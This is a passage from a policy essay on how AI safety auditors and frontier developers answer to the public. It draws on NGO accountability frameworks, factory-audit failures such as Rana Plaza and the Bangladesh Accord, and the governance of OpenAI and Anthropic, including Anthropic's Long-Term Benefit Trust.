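Brown and Moore propose a different solution, written for people who run NGOs. They argue that an NGO has no obvious "principal", meaning the party whose wishes should come first. Donors have a claim because they have paid, clients because the organisation exists for them, and partners because of the work they do. Letting the most powerful group decide would be prudent but would defeat the purpose of NGOs that exist to give the powerless more say. Brown and Moore conclude that leaders should treat accountability as a strategic choice and decide whose demands to accept based on what would best advance the organisation's mission. A sound strategy has to produce something of public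 value, attract enough support and legitimacy to survive, and stay within what the organisation and its partners can do.

The right choice then depends on what the NGO does. NGOs that deliver services may owe most to donors and regulators, and NGOs that train people to help themselves may owe most to those people. NGOs that try to change policy have to satisfy their constituents and also explain themselves to the institutions they criticise. Brown and Moore write that such an NGO can base its right to be heard on widely shared values, expertise, or the people it represents. METR relies mostly on expertise, which other specialists can test. If it began to speak on behalf of the public, it would also owe the public some influence over what it said.

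This is sensible advice for a manager, but it gives the public little protection because it lets an organisation choose whom it answers to. An auditor might reasonably decide that, because its mission depends on access to developers' records, developers' wishes should come first. Brown and Moore describe a case in which only one group's interests counted. Auditors at an international NGO found that a local partner had padded an expense account, and they immediately ended the large children's programme it ran. No other partner was available to take it over, and nobody had discussed what closing it would mean for the children. The auditors were right about the expenses and had protected the donors' money, but they had never regarded the children as people to whom they owed anything.

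### What the frameworks require

According to Grant and Keohane, the One World Trust, a British charity, rated the accountability of seven NGOs, six companies and five multilateral organisations in 2003. It used eight criteria. Four concerned internal matters, such as how much control members had, and four concerned outsiders, such as whether they could complain. NGOs had been demanding accountability from other organisations, but the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. With so few organisations in each group, however, only a very large difference would have been significant.

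The Trust later rearranged its criteria into the Global Accountability Framework, which has four dimensions. Transparency means giving people timely and usable information about what the organisation does and how it decides. Participation means letting them play an active part in decisions that affect them. Evaluation means checking progress against stated goals, reporting the results and learning from them. Complaint and response means that people can object to a decision and expect an investigation and a reply.

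The AA1000 principles come from AccountAbility, a consulting and standards firm, and companies use them mainly when they report on their social and environmental effects. The 2018 version has four principles. An organisation should give people a say in decisions that affect them (inclusivity), identify the issues that matter most to itself and to those people (materiality), act on those issues openly (responsiveness), and measure how its actions affect the wider world (impact).

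| Framework | What an organisation has to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Global Accountability Framework | Disclose information, involve the people affected, evaluate its work, and answer complaints | The One World Trust's researchers, whose later ratings concentrated on policies and management systems |
| AA1000 principles | Involve stakeholders, find the issues that matter, respond to them, and measure its impact | An assurance firm that the organisation itself hires |
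| Brown and Moore's strategic approach | Decide which stakeholders matter most to its mission, make them specific promises, and keep those promises | The chosen stakeholders, as far as they have the power |

The right-hand column lists the weaknesses. None of these arrangements gives the people affected an inspector of their own. Codes that NGOs write for themselves often have the same fault. For example, *NGO Accountability*, an article about a shared NGO charter, lists a reporting and review system among the next steps, so the NGOs made their promises before there was any way to check them. Groups of peer organisations can do better. Moore and colleagues describe several large child-sponsorship charities that wrote clear common standards after critical press coverage threatened their income. The charities wanted to reassure donors, but children and their families could benefit from the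 standards too.

The Global Accountability Framework is the most useful of the three for testing premise 2, because its dimensions concern what outsiders can learn and do.

### Applying the framework to a developer

**Transparency.** A frontier developer would need a public rule about which safety information it discloses, which it withholds and on what grounds, and someone outside the company would need to be able to review each refusal to disclose. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic already discloses more about its worst possible accidents than most companies in other industries do about theirs, but it decides what to redact. It reported in a prospectus for investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anyone could read the prospectus, but people would not normally look there for news about a catastrophic risk.

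**Participation.** To meet this requirement, a developer would have to give people outside the company some influence over its thresholds and the level of risk it accepts before it settles them. Grant and Keohane suggest that global institutions could borrow the "notice and comment" procedure from administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites objections and has to consider them. A developer could do the same with each new version of its safety framework. Anthropic's board has to consult only the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is not an outside body. In 2023, however, Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. This shows that a developer can consult ordinary people, though the exercise concerned how a model should behave, not how much risk of catastrophe people should have to accept.

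A developer would satisfy the evaluation dimension by comparing its conduct with its promises, publishing failures as well as successes, and letting someone else check the comparison. Current practice is strongest on this dimension because Anthropic has disclosed its own lapses and promised a yearly outside review of its procedures, and METR has published criticism. But the people at risk have no say in what the reviewers examine.

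**Complaint and response.** This dimension would require a channel open to anyone with a plausible concern, an investigator independent of the people who made the decision, a deadline for the reply, and some remedy. The World Bank's Inspection Panel is the best-known model. People who believe the Bank harmed them by breaking its own policies can ask the panel to investigate. Developers have some narrower channels, such as bug bounties, but no designated channel for someone who thinks a company has set a threshold too high.

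A complaints procedure also depends on the other dimensions. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have complained about the gap in its biological-weapons filters, because nobody outside knew of it. Even a good procedure may not change how people work. Ebrahim told a US House of Representatives committee that the World Bank had improved its complaint and response mechanisms since the early 1990s, but that its staff still had hardly any more incentive to answer to the communities their projects affected.

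### Applying it to an auditor

**Transparency.** A non-profit auditor could satisfy much of this dimension without revealing a developer's secrets. It would publish an independence policy covering its donors, payments from developers, its staff's investments and previous employers, and whether staff may later work for a company they have audited. With each report, it would also publish the terms of access. METR already does some of this by disclosing how it is funded and what rights Anthropic had over its reports. Readers can therefore see how much control Anthropic had, but not what it removed. Somebody also has to check whether the auditor follows its published policy.

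**Participation.** People at risk should have some say in what the auditor investigates and how cautious it is when the evidence is unclear. METR's recent work on Anthropic focused on automated research and on AI systems that might behave badly in high-stakes settings. Those may well be the right subjects, but a panel of members of the public might have asked first about biological weapons, and METR had no obligation to consult one. The audit standards board that Manheim and colleagues propose could settle such priorities, as long as the people whom models could harm had real votes on it.

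**Evaluation.** An auditor should publish its mistakes, revisit its conclusions when new evidence appears, and let competent rivals examine its methods. METR gave a wide range with its estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, which makes the estimate easier to judge later. But a rival could not repeat the analysis without the confidential data. The best substitute might be for a second auditor to see the same records under the same restrictions, as the marine certification body did when it checked the figures for the Brent Spar.

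The imbalance between developers and the public is greatest when they want to contest an audit. A developer can object to a draft before publication, and under some agreements it can remove passages or stop the report. A reader who thinks the auditor was too lenient can only send an email. An auditor could reduce this imbalance by letting outsiders and the developer's employees challenge its findings. Someone other than the original assessors would decide each challenge, and the auditor would publish the result. Giving complainants a veto would be a mistake, because developers would use it more often than anyone else and with better lawyers.

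An organisation's size affects how much formal accountability it needs. Grant and Keohane think that NGOs without formal accountability do less harm than states without it, because most NGOs rely on their reputations alone and lose influence if they raise too many false alarms. They worry more about NGOs that keep their credibility despite their mistakes. Openness and criticism from peers are probably enough for a small evaluator that publishes opinions, but they are not enough for one whose approval a company needs before it can sell a model.

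### If everyone is affected

Grant and Keohane raise a difficulty with accountability to those affected by a decision. If being affected were enough to earn a part in making the decision, anyone who buys petrol could demand a place at OPEC's meetings. An epidemic caused with a model's help could reach anyone alive, so an AI auditor would have to answer to all of humanity, a group nobody can represent. Few people think of themselves as belonging to a world public that could choose representatives. Grant and Keohane cite surveys of 70 countries in the 1990s, in which only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

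This objection is not decisive, because the auditor does not make rules for everyone. Most of what it owes people is an explanation and a willingness to correct mistakes, and it can publish one explanation for everyone. It needs representatives only for choices such as which dangers to examine first. A panel of people chosen at random could make those choices reasonably well, as juries do in trials. A panel drawn from one country would neglect foreigners, as national governments do, and recruiting from many countries would be expensive and still imperfect. Even so, such a panel would represent more of the people at risk than any AI auditor or developer consults now.

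The panel might also disagree with the experts. Brown and Moore mention programmes that offer birth control to people who would rather have food or income, and observe that clients' satisfaction can be a poor measure of success. A rainforest community's approval of a project, for instance, does not show that the forest's species are safer. An audit panel might likewise worry about the most publicised dangers and ignore a duller one that specialists consider worse.

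One way to handle this is to have specialists decide what a model can do and how a company behaved, without having to soften their findings for anyone, while the panel decides how much risk is tolerable. These questions are often hard to separate, however. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, for instance, extended well above and below the company's threshold. Whether to treat the threshold as crossed on that evidence depends partly on statistics and partly on how cautious one wants to be. An auditor can report its estimate and range, state separately what it would conclude under more and less cautious standards, and let the panel choose the standard in advance. If the panel chose after seeing the results, people would suspect it of picking the answer it wanted.

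### What happened when the beneficiaries took charge

Participation can also be just for show. *Downward Accountability in Unequal Alliances* (Andrews, 2014) quotes the political scientist Adil Najam, who called much of what NGOs did in the name of participation a "sham ritual". An organisation that holds a meeting, records everyone's opinions and then does what it had already planned has used the participants' time to improve its own image. Asking what the participants could have changed helps distinguish real participation from this kind.

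Andrews studied an unusual case in which the people receiving aid could change a great deal about how NGOs worked. The Zapatistas, an indigenous movement in the Mexican state of Chiapas, rebelled in 1994 and afterwards received help from many NGOs. They refused government support and depended on NGO money, but resented outsiders who decided what their villages needed. From about 1999 they told the NGOs to ask formal permission for projects and to hand over control of bank accounts and financial records. They also told the NGOs to let the movement distribute donations among its 38 base communities, with a tenth of every donation going to the movement as a whole.

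Andrews traced how 77 NGOs based in the United States and Mexico responded. She interviewed the leaders of 40 and relied on documents, news reports and word of mouth for the other 37. Twenty-six accepted the demands and changed how they worked. Another 36 dropped out, although 12 of these re-formed as new organisations that accepted the movement's terms. The remaining 15 started after 2002, when the new terms were already familiar.

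All 24 of the NGOs that left for good had to report to foundations or government funders. The 26 that adapted and the 12 that re-formed all avoided such requirements, and raised money by selling coffee and crafts, running speaking tours, collecting members' contributions or finding grants with very loose conditions. The leader of one NGO that left, which Andrews calls Justice International, believed in sharing power with the Zapatistas. They kept rearranging her programme, and at first she tried to gloss over the disruption in her reports. But her funders wanted photographs, testimonies, charts and results, which she could not supply for a programme that kept changing. Another NGO had funding for women's literacy classes in a single village. The Zapatistas wanted classes for women from all their communities, the funders would not change the plan, and the classes ended.

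Unrestricted funding was not enough by itself. NGO workers still had to give up projects they had spent years on, and one compared it to mourning. Living close to the people affected seems to have persuaded them. All 15 NGOs whose staff lived in Zapatista communities eventually agreed to change, three of them by disbanding and re-forming. Their staff had seen what happened when nobody consulted the villagers. For example, one organisation had tried to get villagers to breed rabbits for food, but the villagers grew fond of the rabbits and refused to kill them. These NGOs then pressured others farther away through friendships, newsletters and gossip about organisations that behaved badly.

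The two groups' funding differs sharply, but this does not prove that reporting duties drove the 24 away. Andrews started with well-known organisations and followed their contacts rather than choosing NGOs at random, and most of those she studied were smaller and more radical than the average aid agency. Some also changed their funding because they had decided to accept the demands. The Mexico Solidarity Network, for instance, gave up foundation grants and started a study-abroad programme to support itself. An NGO's funding may therefore reflect its priorities as well as limit them. AbouAssi and Trent interviewed 16 staff members at three Lebanese environmental NGOs that shared a donor, and found that the three reacted differently when the donor changed its priorities. Three organisations are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that NGOs with the same donor can behave differently.

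Andrews's findings are less encouraging for AI auditors than they may look. The Zapatistas were well organised and willing to lose money to make their point, and an NGO could not run a project in their villages without them. People at risk from AI models have no such leverage over an auditor, which can finish its work without meeting any of them. Proximity may even work against them, because an assessor who spends months inside a developer gets to know its engineers and sees their difficulties at first hand, as the NGO workers did with the villagers, and may come to share the engineers' views.

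Premise 2 can still be true, but an auditor's good intentions are not enough to make it true. Someone who represents the people at risk would need leverage comparable to the Zapatistas' power to shut out a project, such as the ability to dismiss the auditor for neglecting its duties or to withhold the public appointment its standing depends on. Donors would have to give without dictating results, and other auditors would have to be willing to criticise the auditor. All of this is feasible, since courts and public inspectorates already work under similar arrangements. But METR and the other private evaluators answer to the public mainly by choice and could stop doing so.

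## When the stakeholders are customers and investors

AI developers already have to answer to customers, who pay for their models, and investors, who pay for the computers that train them. Either group can ask hard questions and take its money elsewhere if it dislikes the answers. If their demands also protected everyone else, the public would have less need for its own auditor.

### Why these two groups come first

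*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposes that when managers cannot satisfy everyone, whom they attend to depends on three attributes. A group has power if it can get the company to do something it would not otherwise do. It has legitimacy if people generally see its claim as proper. Its claim is urgent if it matters a great deal to the group and cannot wait. The more of these attributes managers think a group has, the more priority, or "salience", they give it.

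A large customer whose contract is about to expire has all three attributes, and so does an investor whose money the company needs this quarter. People who might die in an epidemic have a proper claim and arguably an urgent one, but no power. Mitchell and colleagues call such groups "dependent" because they need someone stronger to take up their cause. Their example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which Alaskan residents had to rely on the state government and the courts. Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld later surveyed the heads of 80 large American companies for *Who Matters to CEOs?* (1999), and these executives gave higher priority to the groups they rated higher on the three attributes. Because the same executives supplied both ratings, the survey is better evidence of how they think than of how they act. The theory also describes only whom managers put first, which may differ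 from whom they should.

Much of the power that customers and investors have comes from being able to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation that is getting worse (exit) from staying and complaining (voice), and explained that managers listen harder to complaints from people who could leave. A customer can switch to another developer, and an investor can sell. A person at risk from an epidemic has no similar way out, because refusing to use a model doesn't protect them from people who do use it.

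Exit can also remove the customers who would have complained most. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The most demanding shippers had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railways' losses. A careful bank worried about a developer's safety record might likewise move quietly to a rival, leaving the developer with customers who care less about safety.

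Customers and investors have stronger legal claims too. A customer can sue over a broken contract, and a shareholder can sue over a false prospectus. Someone who is neither may also be able to sue, but only after a model has harmed them, and they would have to show that the model caused the harm.

### Where their protection runs out

If a developer hires an honest and capable auditor to satisfy its customers and investors, the audit could still fail the public at four points.

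Customers and investors tend to ask for audits of the risks that affect them. A hospital buying an AI system wants to know whether it will leak patients' records or invent a diagnosis. It has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

Second, an auditor working for customers reports to them, usually in confidence. A buyer might learn that a safeguard had failed for months but be barred by contract from telling anyone.

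A customer who discovers that a model endangers other people may still keep buying it because it is useful and because one departure would change little. Some customers punish developers for caution. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the US government moved to restrict its business with the company after Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The courts have given mixed rulings on the dispute, but whoever was right, a very large customer used its buying power to push for fewer limits.

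The last point is whose losses they count, and here good intentions and full information may not help at all.

### A safeguard that is worth buying and that nobody buys

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The accident would cost the company, its customers and its investors a total of $2 billion, and everyone else $98 billion.

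| Who | Loss in an accident | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard | Saving minus what they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, its customers and investors | $2 billion | $10 million | −$90 million |
| Everyone else | $98 billion | $490 million | +$490 million |
| Everyone together | $100 billion | $500 million | +$400 million |

The expected saving is the loss multiplied by the half-percentage-point reduction in risk. The first group would pay $100 million to save $10 million, so it rejects the safeguard, although society as a whole would gain five times the safeguard's cost.

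The safeguard is worth its price to the group making the decision only if that group bears a large enough share of the loss. If the share is *s*, the safeguard saves the group 0.005 × *s* × $100 billion, which reaches $100 million when *s* is 20 per cent. In the example the group bears 2 per cent. A law that made the company pay an extra $18 billion in damages would raise the share to 20 per cent, and so would giving some of the decision to people who bear the other losses.

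Everyone in this example is honest, and the customers and investors would still turn the safeguard down if an auditor reported every figure to them correctly. Real investors and engineers do not decide purely by arithmetic, since they have consciences and would live through the same epidemic as everyone else. Some safeguards are also not worth having. If this one cut the risk by only a tenth as much, it would save $50 million and cost $100 million, and society would be right to refuse it.

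### Factories inspected for their buyers

Clothing brands have relied on audits of this kind since the 1990s, when reports of sweatshops began to embarrass them. They buy from factories they do not own, often in countries with few government inspectors, and expect those factories to pass private inspections.

In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local contractor had carried out the inspection. About three weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 people there, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but inspectors check exits because they can't predict how a fire will start.

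The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount retailer. A certificate gives a buyer like KiK a reason to keep ordering. The workers had not chosen the inspector and had no agreement they could enforce against the brands. A survivor and three relatives of the dead sued KiK in Germany, but the court dismissed their case in 2019 because they had brought it too late under Pakistani law. KiK had by then agreed, through negotiation, to pay more than $5 million in compensation.

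Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but managers of the building's five garment factories ordered their workers back in. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories under a code of conduct that European retailers used. The code covered matters such as working hours and fire exits, and the retailers had not asked the auditors to assess whether the building was structurally sound.

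Better auditors might have saved lives at Ali Enterprises in Karachi, where the auditors missed a danger they should have looked for. The auditors at Rana Plaza in Dhaka had no instructions to look for the danger that mattered, so even excellent ones would have needed a different client, or one with different concerns.

Most audited factories don't have fires or collapses like these, but the ordinary results of audits were also modest. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone achieved little. Conditions improved more where Nike also helped suppliers reorganise their work. Cancelling orders, the obvious penalty, can hurt the workers the audit was meant to protect. The brand keeps its good name, but workers can lose their jobs, and the factory's next buyer may check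 conditions less carefully.

### When the workers' unions signed the contract

A few weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, two global union federations and a group of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered over 1,600 factories. The brands still paid for the inspections but no longer controlled them. Unions and brands had the same number of seats on the governing committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

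Engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the Accord published the findings and the repair plan. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Workers could complain and could refuse to enter a building they thought unsafe. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They took two brands to arbitration in 2016, and one settled for $2.3 million, most of which paid for repairs.

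By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the dangers found in the first inspections by the time the original agreement ended in 2018, and over 90 per cent by 2020. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in other manufacturing industries. After Rana Plaza, an index of the garment workers' conditions rose by a large amount, about 0.8 standard deviations, relative to the other workers.

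It is harder to show that the unions' role caused it. Bangladesh also raised its minimum wage and came under heavy international pressure. A separate group of mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety without unions as parties to the agreement. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. In an experiment with 84 factories that supplied Alliance members, Boudreau (2024), *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, found that pressure from buyers made the factories' safety committees work better. Buyers can evidently do a great deal when they are under scrutiny after more than a thousand deaths. Under the Accord, unlike the Alliance, unions could enforce the promises after the attention faded.

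The scope of the inspections still mattered. In 2017, a boiler exploded and killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory the Accord's engineers had inspected. The inspections did not cover boilers at the time, and the Accord added them afterwards. A similar agreement began in Pakistan in 2023, more than ten years after the Karachi fire.

An AI version of the Accord would need someone to sign on behalf of the people at risk. Garment workers share a building and can see the cracks in it, and they had unions before the disaster. Most people an AI accident could harm have never met and cannot inspect the systems. A developer's employees are the closest equivalent to the garment workers, since they know the hazards and the company cannot operate without them, but many also own its shares and so have an investor's interests too.

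### Who could reverse a board's decision

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they had power over its board. The board belonged to a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, and OpenAI had warned investors that the mission took priority over their profits. On 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire them. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

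The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not uphold the decision against people who could leave and take the company's value with them. The episode is better evidence of that limit on the board's power than of profit defeating safety, which is how people often describe it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review instead blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Employees may also have had good reasons to think the board was wrong.

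*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies face more pressure to shed their social commitments from "superstakeholders" than from shareholders. Superstakeholders are people and firms the company depends on, such as scarce engineers and suppliers of computing power, who also hold large stakes in its future profits. That dependence gives them influence without votes. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way market pressure leads companies to shed such commitments. The usual remedy is to protect the board from shareholders, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did, but the chapter argues that this guards against the wrong people.

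Anthropic depends heavily on such partners. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold $26 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These companies make chips or rent out computing power. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Google also sells competing models. Most of these partners' shares carry no votes, but Microsoft was able to influence OpenAI in 2023 without votes.

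Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. That $70 billion is roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, so a long pause in selling new models would be expensive. It would still be possible, since Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing.

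OpenAI has changed its structure since 2023. A non-profit foundation now controls the business, owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint or remove every director. As Stokel-Walker explains, an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair does not sit on the commercial board, but many of the foundation's directors do. Under OpenAI's own framework, Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes. The foundation is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is now seeking, the foundation's stake would be worth about $325 billion, and halting a major release could reduce the money it has for charity.

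OpenAI has yet to list its shares. Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, had already listed in June.

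### Anthropic's Trust and its public benefit duty

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, says that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

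This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it gives people at risk no way to make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and courts give directors wide discretion over how to strike it. Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of the group that promoted this kind of company, wrote in ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* that the structure alone is not enough if no shareholders are willing to hold the company to it.

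The stock-market listing makes it easier for shareholders to bring such a case. Delaware law normally requires them to own 2 per cent of the company between them, but $2 million worth of shares is enough if the company is listed. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. A campaign group could raise the money, but persuading a judge that the directors had gone beyond their very wide discretion would be much harder.

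Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide the accountability that the legal form lacks. The Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who held seats in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees hold one special share, which lets them elect a majority of the board. Another special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them.

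Accounts differ on how strong the Trust is. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The Tech Portal credits it with four of the seven directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, gives more detail and suggests the Trust is weaker. The Trust elects three directors, and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of the shareholder votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will likely control, according to the report.

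The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require its members to be independent directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, so the Trust, which is meant to check the founders, has made it easier for a founder to help choose the directors.

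The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or block a model by itself. It can replace directors and hope the new ones act differently, which is slow if a dangerous model is about to go on sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and describes the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The Trust's influence over audits may matter more in practice, because it can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

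*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trustees also elect one another and that the agreement governing them is not public. The Harvard Law Review chapter quotes the company's lawyers as saying that Anthropic and groups of its long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement. The people put at risk by the company's decisions cannot. The chapter remarks that shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but presumably would not sue trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe.

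On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have enough votes to keep that promise against the wishes of public shareholders. They are also large investors. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares in October, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. The arrangement may work well while the founders mean what they say, but it gives outsiders no way to hold them to that promise.

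### What customers and investors do well

Customers are good at demanding security. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen an independent report on how a supplier protects data, and banking regulators expect it to check. Developers have strong reasons to comply. Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30 per cent earlier (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Anthropic has warned investors that it will depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Some of this security also helps the public, because a thief who breaks into a developer's network to steal customers' data might also steal the model.

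Some investors have reason to care about losses outside the company, because a pension fund or an index fund may own shares in almost every listed business. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such funds can gain by making polluters cut emissions, because climate damage hurts the rest of what they own. The same reasoning applies to the invented safeguard. Suppose a fund owns 5 per cent of the developer and 5 per cent of every other listed company, and $60 billion of the outside loss would fall on those other companies. The fund's share of the safeguard's cost is $5 million a year. Its expected saving is about $15 million (0.5 per cent of 5 per cent of $60 billion), so it should want the safeguard even though an investor who owned only the developer would not.

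Large funds with votes in a developer could therefore be useful allies of the public. At Anthropic, however, the founders' special share leaves them unable to win a vote. This protects the company from short-sighted shareholders, but it also denies influence to the shareholders who consider the damage most broadly. These funds also own shares in chipmakers and rival developers, so they may profit from the whole industry moving fast. They count deaths and harm to people with no investments only where these reduce company profits.

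A developer as valuable as Anthropic also has more to lose than the company in the invented example. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting shares that employees could still claim. An accident that cut that value by 1.4 per cent would cost shareholders $21 billion, which is more than 20 per cent of a $100 billion loss. They would therefore want the safeguard for their own sake. This is a strong reply to the example, provided people can trace the accident to the company.

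But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose that delaying new models costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point. The delay would save society $50 billion a year in expectation. Even if the catastrophe would wipe Anthropic out, the delay would save its shareholders only $7.5 billion, less than the $10 billion it costs, so on financial grounds they would rather take the risk. Anthropic itself has warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

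US securities law also lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important to investors, and they need not prove that the company intended to deceive them. This makes a prospectus a more reliable place to look for bad news than a company blog. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research.

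However, the law punishes false statements, so a company may truthfully describe a terrible risk and carry on. A promise as vague as "we take safety seriously" is also very hard to prove false. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, charged Boeing with misleading investors about the safety of its 737 MAX, and Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle. The charges concerned what Boeing said after the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people, not how it had designed the aircraft.

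| Risk | How customers and investors help | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' data | Customers demand security audits and can leave after a breach | Harm to people whose data the customer holds |
| Theft of a model | Security audits cover some of the defences, and investors want to protect a valuable asset | What the thief does to other people |
| An accident that people quickly trace to the developer | The share price falls and customers leave | Losses greater than the company's value |
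| Misuse that nobody can trace to a particular model | Very little, since they have nothing to react to | Almost all of the harm |
| A catastrophe that no company could pay for | Diversified investors may object, if they have enough votes | Deaths, and losses to people without investments |

An auditor working for the public could reasonably rely on a good security audit that a bank had already demanded. The auditor should spend most of its effort on untraceable misuse and on catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, because a paying client is unlikely to commission that work.

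## Watchdogs that grade developers without their consent

Some organisations assess frontier developers without their consent. They don't sign contracts with the developers, so no company can narrow their questions or veto their reports. They can also examine dangers that customers and investors have little reason to pay anyone to investigate. But they have no right to see confidential records, and work mostly from what companies choose to publish.

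### How seven reviewers arrive at a C+

A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The July edition, the fourth, covers nine companies. The Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release and whether employees can safely report concerns. They sorted the indicators into six domains. Seven outside experts, whom the Institute describes as volunteers, graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best.

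The Institute does not assign weights to the indicators within a domain, so two reviewers can grade the same evidence differently if one cares most about testing before release and the other cares most about bug bounties. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, although one contains ten indicators and three contain only four.

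Companies can explain their practices before the grading by answering a 35-question survey, and five of the nine did. Anyone can email corrections after publication. However, answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company that does not respond can lose marks even if its practices are sound.

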